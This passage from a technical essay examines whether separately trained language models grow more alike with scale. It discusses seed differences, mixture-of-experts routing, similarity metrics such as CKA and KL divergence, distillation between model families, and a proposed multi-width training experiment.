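If each of two models independently has probability $q$ of having learned a fact, the chance that only one has learned it is $2q(1-q)$. This is 0.18 when $q$ is 0.1, rises to 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5, and falls back to 0.18 when $q$ is 0.9. Two small models therefore agree on most rare facts because neither has learned them. As models grow, they become more likely to disagree about a given fact, then less likely as it becomes common for both to have learned it. Larger models also start to learn even rarer facts, which creates new disagreements. The Pythia results partly fit this account, since predictions of rare tokens were less alike at the end of training than at the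 start.

Larger models should therefore be more similar to each other on common text, but not necessarily on material they have only partly learned. The overall similarity score depends on how much of the test material falls into that second group.

### Are the largest models like the tested ones?

The multi-seed language models in the table are mostly dense transformers, but many recent large models are sparse. In a mixture of experts, the most common sparse design, each layer contains many subnetworks called experts, and a trained router sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model can have hundreds of billions of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for any one token, so its parameter count overstates the number of units over which seed differences can average out.

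Routing also gives two runs a new way to differ. If both divide tokens among experts in the same way, reordering the experts is enough to match them up. But if one run has an expert for numbers and the other spreads numbers over several experts, no reordering will make the experts match.

There is little evidence on this point. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied more between the three runs than between any of the datasets or recipes the paper tested, though the language and length of the model's reasoning hardly varied. The paper does not establish whether routing amplifies differences between seeds. Because all three runs started from the same pretrained model, the result also does not show how different two separately pretrained mixture-of-experts models would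 be.

After pretraining, developers train their models further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and reason at length. Identical post-training seems to preserve differences that arose earlier. Chang and colleagues found that refusals correlated at 0.98 between two post-trained copies of one pretrained model, compared with 0.81 between models with different pretraining seeds. Companies that use different post-training add further differences.

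*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the KL divergence between many pairs of language models on the same 10,000 texts, in bits per byte of text.

| Comparison | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia models with 410 million parameters, different seeds | about 0.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
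| A model before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 |
| Two models of the same type, such as Llama 2 (median) | 0.95 |
| Two models of any type (median) | 2.2 |

Fine-tuning typically changed a model's outputs about four times as much as a new seed did. The comparison is imprecise because the fine-tuned models weren't Pythia models, and because the test texts came from the collection Pythia was trained on, which may make Pythia models with different seeds look unusually similar.

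A convergence trend measured under one training procedure may not hold under another. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that the procedure can matter in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it with linear maps. As in other two-layer linear networks, low error alone doesn't fix the distances between inputs in the hidden layer. The training procedure selects one of the possible hidden layers, so it determines whether separate runs agree on those distances. Several of the paper's predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions, so the result is more a reason for caution than a prediction about other networks.

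### Does the score mean the same at every size?

Higher raw similarity scores aren't enough to show that larger models converge more strongly, because the similarity expected by chance grows with layer width for many common measures, as Gröger and colleagues showed. With 1,025 test inputs, the CKA expected by chance is low for layers of 128 independent units, but keeping it as low for layers of 8,192 units would take about 65,500 inputs. Calibrating the scores can correct for this.

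A fixed test can also become easier as models grow. If two large models can each predict most next words in a text with near certainty, they will agree on those words whatever else they have learned. The rise in agreement is real but partly reflects the choice of text. Testing on text that the largest models still predict poorly would show whether they agree on that too.

Overall, the argument suggests that two runs of the same recipe should make more similar predictions about common text when the models are larger. The averaging argument makes it plausible that whole layers also become more similar, though nobody has tested this in language models of different sizes. There is little reason to expect the same of single units.

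### Different models, similar layers

Comparisons between models from different companies include much larger models, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of size because the models also differ in many other ways. In the table above, two models of different types typically differed about 20 times as much as two Pythia models trained from different seeds.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded each layer's activations at the last token of each problem. They based their main results on the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters and used the two largest as a check.

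The models' layers were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. We would expect the reverse if models become similar by learning the same correct representation of the world.

The pattern varied by subject. It was strong for science and misconceptions, with gaps of 0.110 and 0.084, but almost absent for common sense, at 0.007. In mathematics it reversed, with a gap of −0.122. The unweighted average of these four gaps is 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all problems are pooled. Much of the pooled gap may therefore come from the different mix of subjects among hard and easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics differs because few methods lead to a correct answer. This explanation is close to the contravariance principle, but they proposed it after seeing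 the result.

They also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a problem similarly but reason about it differently. The 0.274 is hard to reconcile with their average CKA of 0.917 in deep layers. They also infer "different reasoning" from layer activations at a single token, without comparing the steps the models took to reach their answers.

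A third experiment tested whether the models use the information they share. A classifier trained on one model's activations was 66% accurate at predicting whether another model would answer correctly, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the relevant directions from the activations, between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers changed. The models may not use this information, or they may hold copies of it elsewhere that the method didn't remove.

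Perhaps the most important result for extrapolation is that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Neighbour overlap, which doesn't have the same bias from width, also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435. Some of the similarity between large transformers may therefore come from their shared design. However, subtracting one score from the other would be wrong, because training can replace the initial similarity with similarity of a different kind.

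Adding the two models of about 70 billion parameters barely changed the scores, which were 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones. This is no sign of stronger convergence with size, but two extra models are too few to establish a trend. CKA values from only about 200 problems per group also include a large chance component, since two unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 50 would score about 0.25.

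Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found that agreement between 16 models was mostly coarse. They ranked the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model and correlated the rankings between models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 for pairs of very close neighbours, where each neighbourhood held 0.5% of the sentences. Part of this drop is expected, because correlations tend to be lower when the values cover a narrow range. The low correlation among close neighbours doesn't contradict the rise in neighbour overlap that Gröger and colleagues reported, since agreement can be low and still grow with capability.

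Wu and Khosla also tested lists of made-up words and still found a correlation of 0.31. Models can therefore agree considerably on meaningless inputs, perhaps because they process spelling and word fragments in similar ways.

### When one model learns from another

Distillation also weakens comparisons between different models. A student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, often by minimising the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and its own. Besides the right answers, the teacher's probabilities reflect its mistakes, its tendencies and its ranking of unlikely words. Ordinary training constrains these features only weakly, so distillation can make models similar in ways that independent training would not.

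A simple model shows the effect. Let each model's output on a question be $c+e$, where $c$ is what every model learns from the data and $e$ is peculiar to one training run. Their variances are $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. If two students of the same teacher each take a share $a^2$ of the variance of $e$ from that teacher, their outputs correlate at

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+a^2\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

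With equal variances, two independent models have a correlation of 0.5, while two students that take half of their peculiarities from the same teacher have a correlation of 0.75. The increase comes entirely from the shared teacher, so it is not evidence about the world or the effect of size.

Such links are common among public models. Google trained the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on a larger model's predictions, and Meta used predictions from Llama 3.1 70B to train Llama 3.2 3B. All four models are in Usama and Chang's sample. They also list both models under the same family in ten of their 91 main pairs. The 91 pairs come from only 14 models, so they amount to far fewer than 91 independent observations.

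Models can also be linked indirectly if their developers train on synthetic text from the same model, or on web pages that people wrote with its help. Since companies rarely publish their full training data, outsiders can't tell how much of the similarity between two models comes from these sources.

Distillation can make models' outputs similar without making their hidden layers similar, so it is most likely to distort comparisons of outputs. It could also distort comparisons of hidden layers, especially if the student starts from part of the teacher's weights, as Llama 3.2 3B did from Llama 3.1 8B.

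### An experiment that would decide

Most of these problems would disappear if one team trained every network. It could use a 16-layer transformer at widths of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, or about 50 million to 13 billion parameters, not counting the token embeddings. Five seeds at each width would give ten pairs of networks to compare per width. All the networks would train on the same text, with learning rates adjusted so that wide networks learn features as strongly as narrow ones.

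The 25 runs would take a large but not prohibitive amount of compute. Magnusson and colleagues use the standard estimate of $6ND$ arithmetic operations to train a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens. By this estimate, the 25 runs would need about $5\times10^{22}$ operations at 100 billion tokens each, and the ten unreleased runs of Madaan and colleagues took about $9\times10^{22}$.

Some pairs of models should differ only in the part of the seed that sets the initial weights, and others only in the part that sets the order of the data. Either part may be enough to produce most of the variation. For models with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from just five models. A few repeats with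 the same seed would also be useful, because tiny differences in how processors round numbers can grow during training. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run with the same seed on different hardware, the repeat's refusals were barely closer to the original's than those of a run with a new seed.

For every pair of networks, researchers would compare each layer with its counterpart in three ways:

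- For single units, they would compute the permutation score before and after a random rotation, using neurons inside the transformer blocks, where theory predicts privileged axes.
- For whole layers, they would compute calibrated Procrustes and CKA scores, along with neighbour overlap and unweighted canonical correlations. The canonical correlations would use the same number of sampled units at every width.
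- For outputs, they would compute the KL divergence separately on common and rare material.

To test the effect of width, researchers would repeat the measurements on the untrained networks and at several points in training. Comparing networks trained on the same number of tokens would show the effect of width, and comparing them at the same loss would show whether that effect remains when performance is equal. The test set would need many more inputs than the widest layer has units. Error estimates would have to treat the network rather than the pair as the unit of observation, because each network appears in four of the ten pairs at its width.

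The team could also test the extrapolation. Before training the widest networks, they would fit curves to the results from the four smaller widths, with and without a floor, and publish the predictions. If the widest networks matched the curve without a floor, that would considerably strengthen the case for expecting still larger models to converge more. A levelling-off would count against it. The team could then use smaller sets of sparse and post-trained models to check whether the same trend holds for them.

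Some of this requires no new training. The three smallest PolyPythias models all have six layers and differ mainly in width, and ten seeds of each are public. Researchers could also apply the same calibrated measures to the larger PolyPythias and to the 20 models that Heineman and colleagues released. The combined results would show how the similarity of hidden layers changes from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, although depth and training data also vary across these models.
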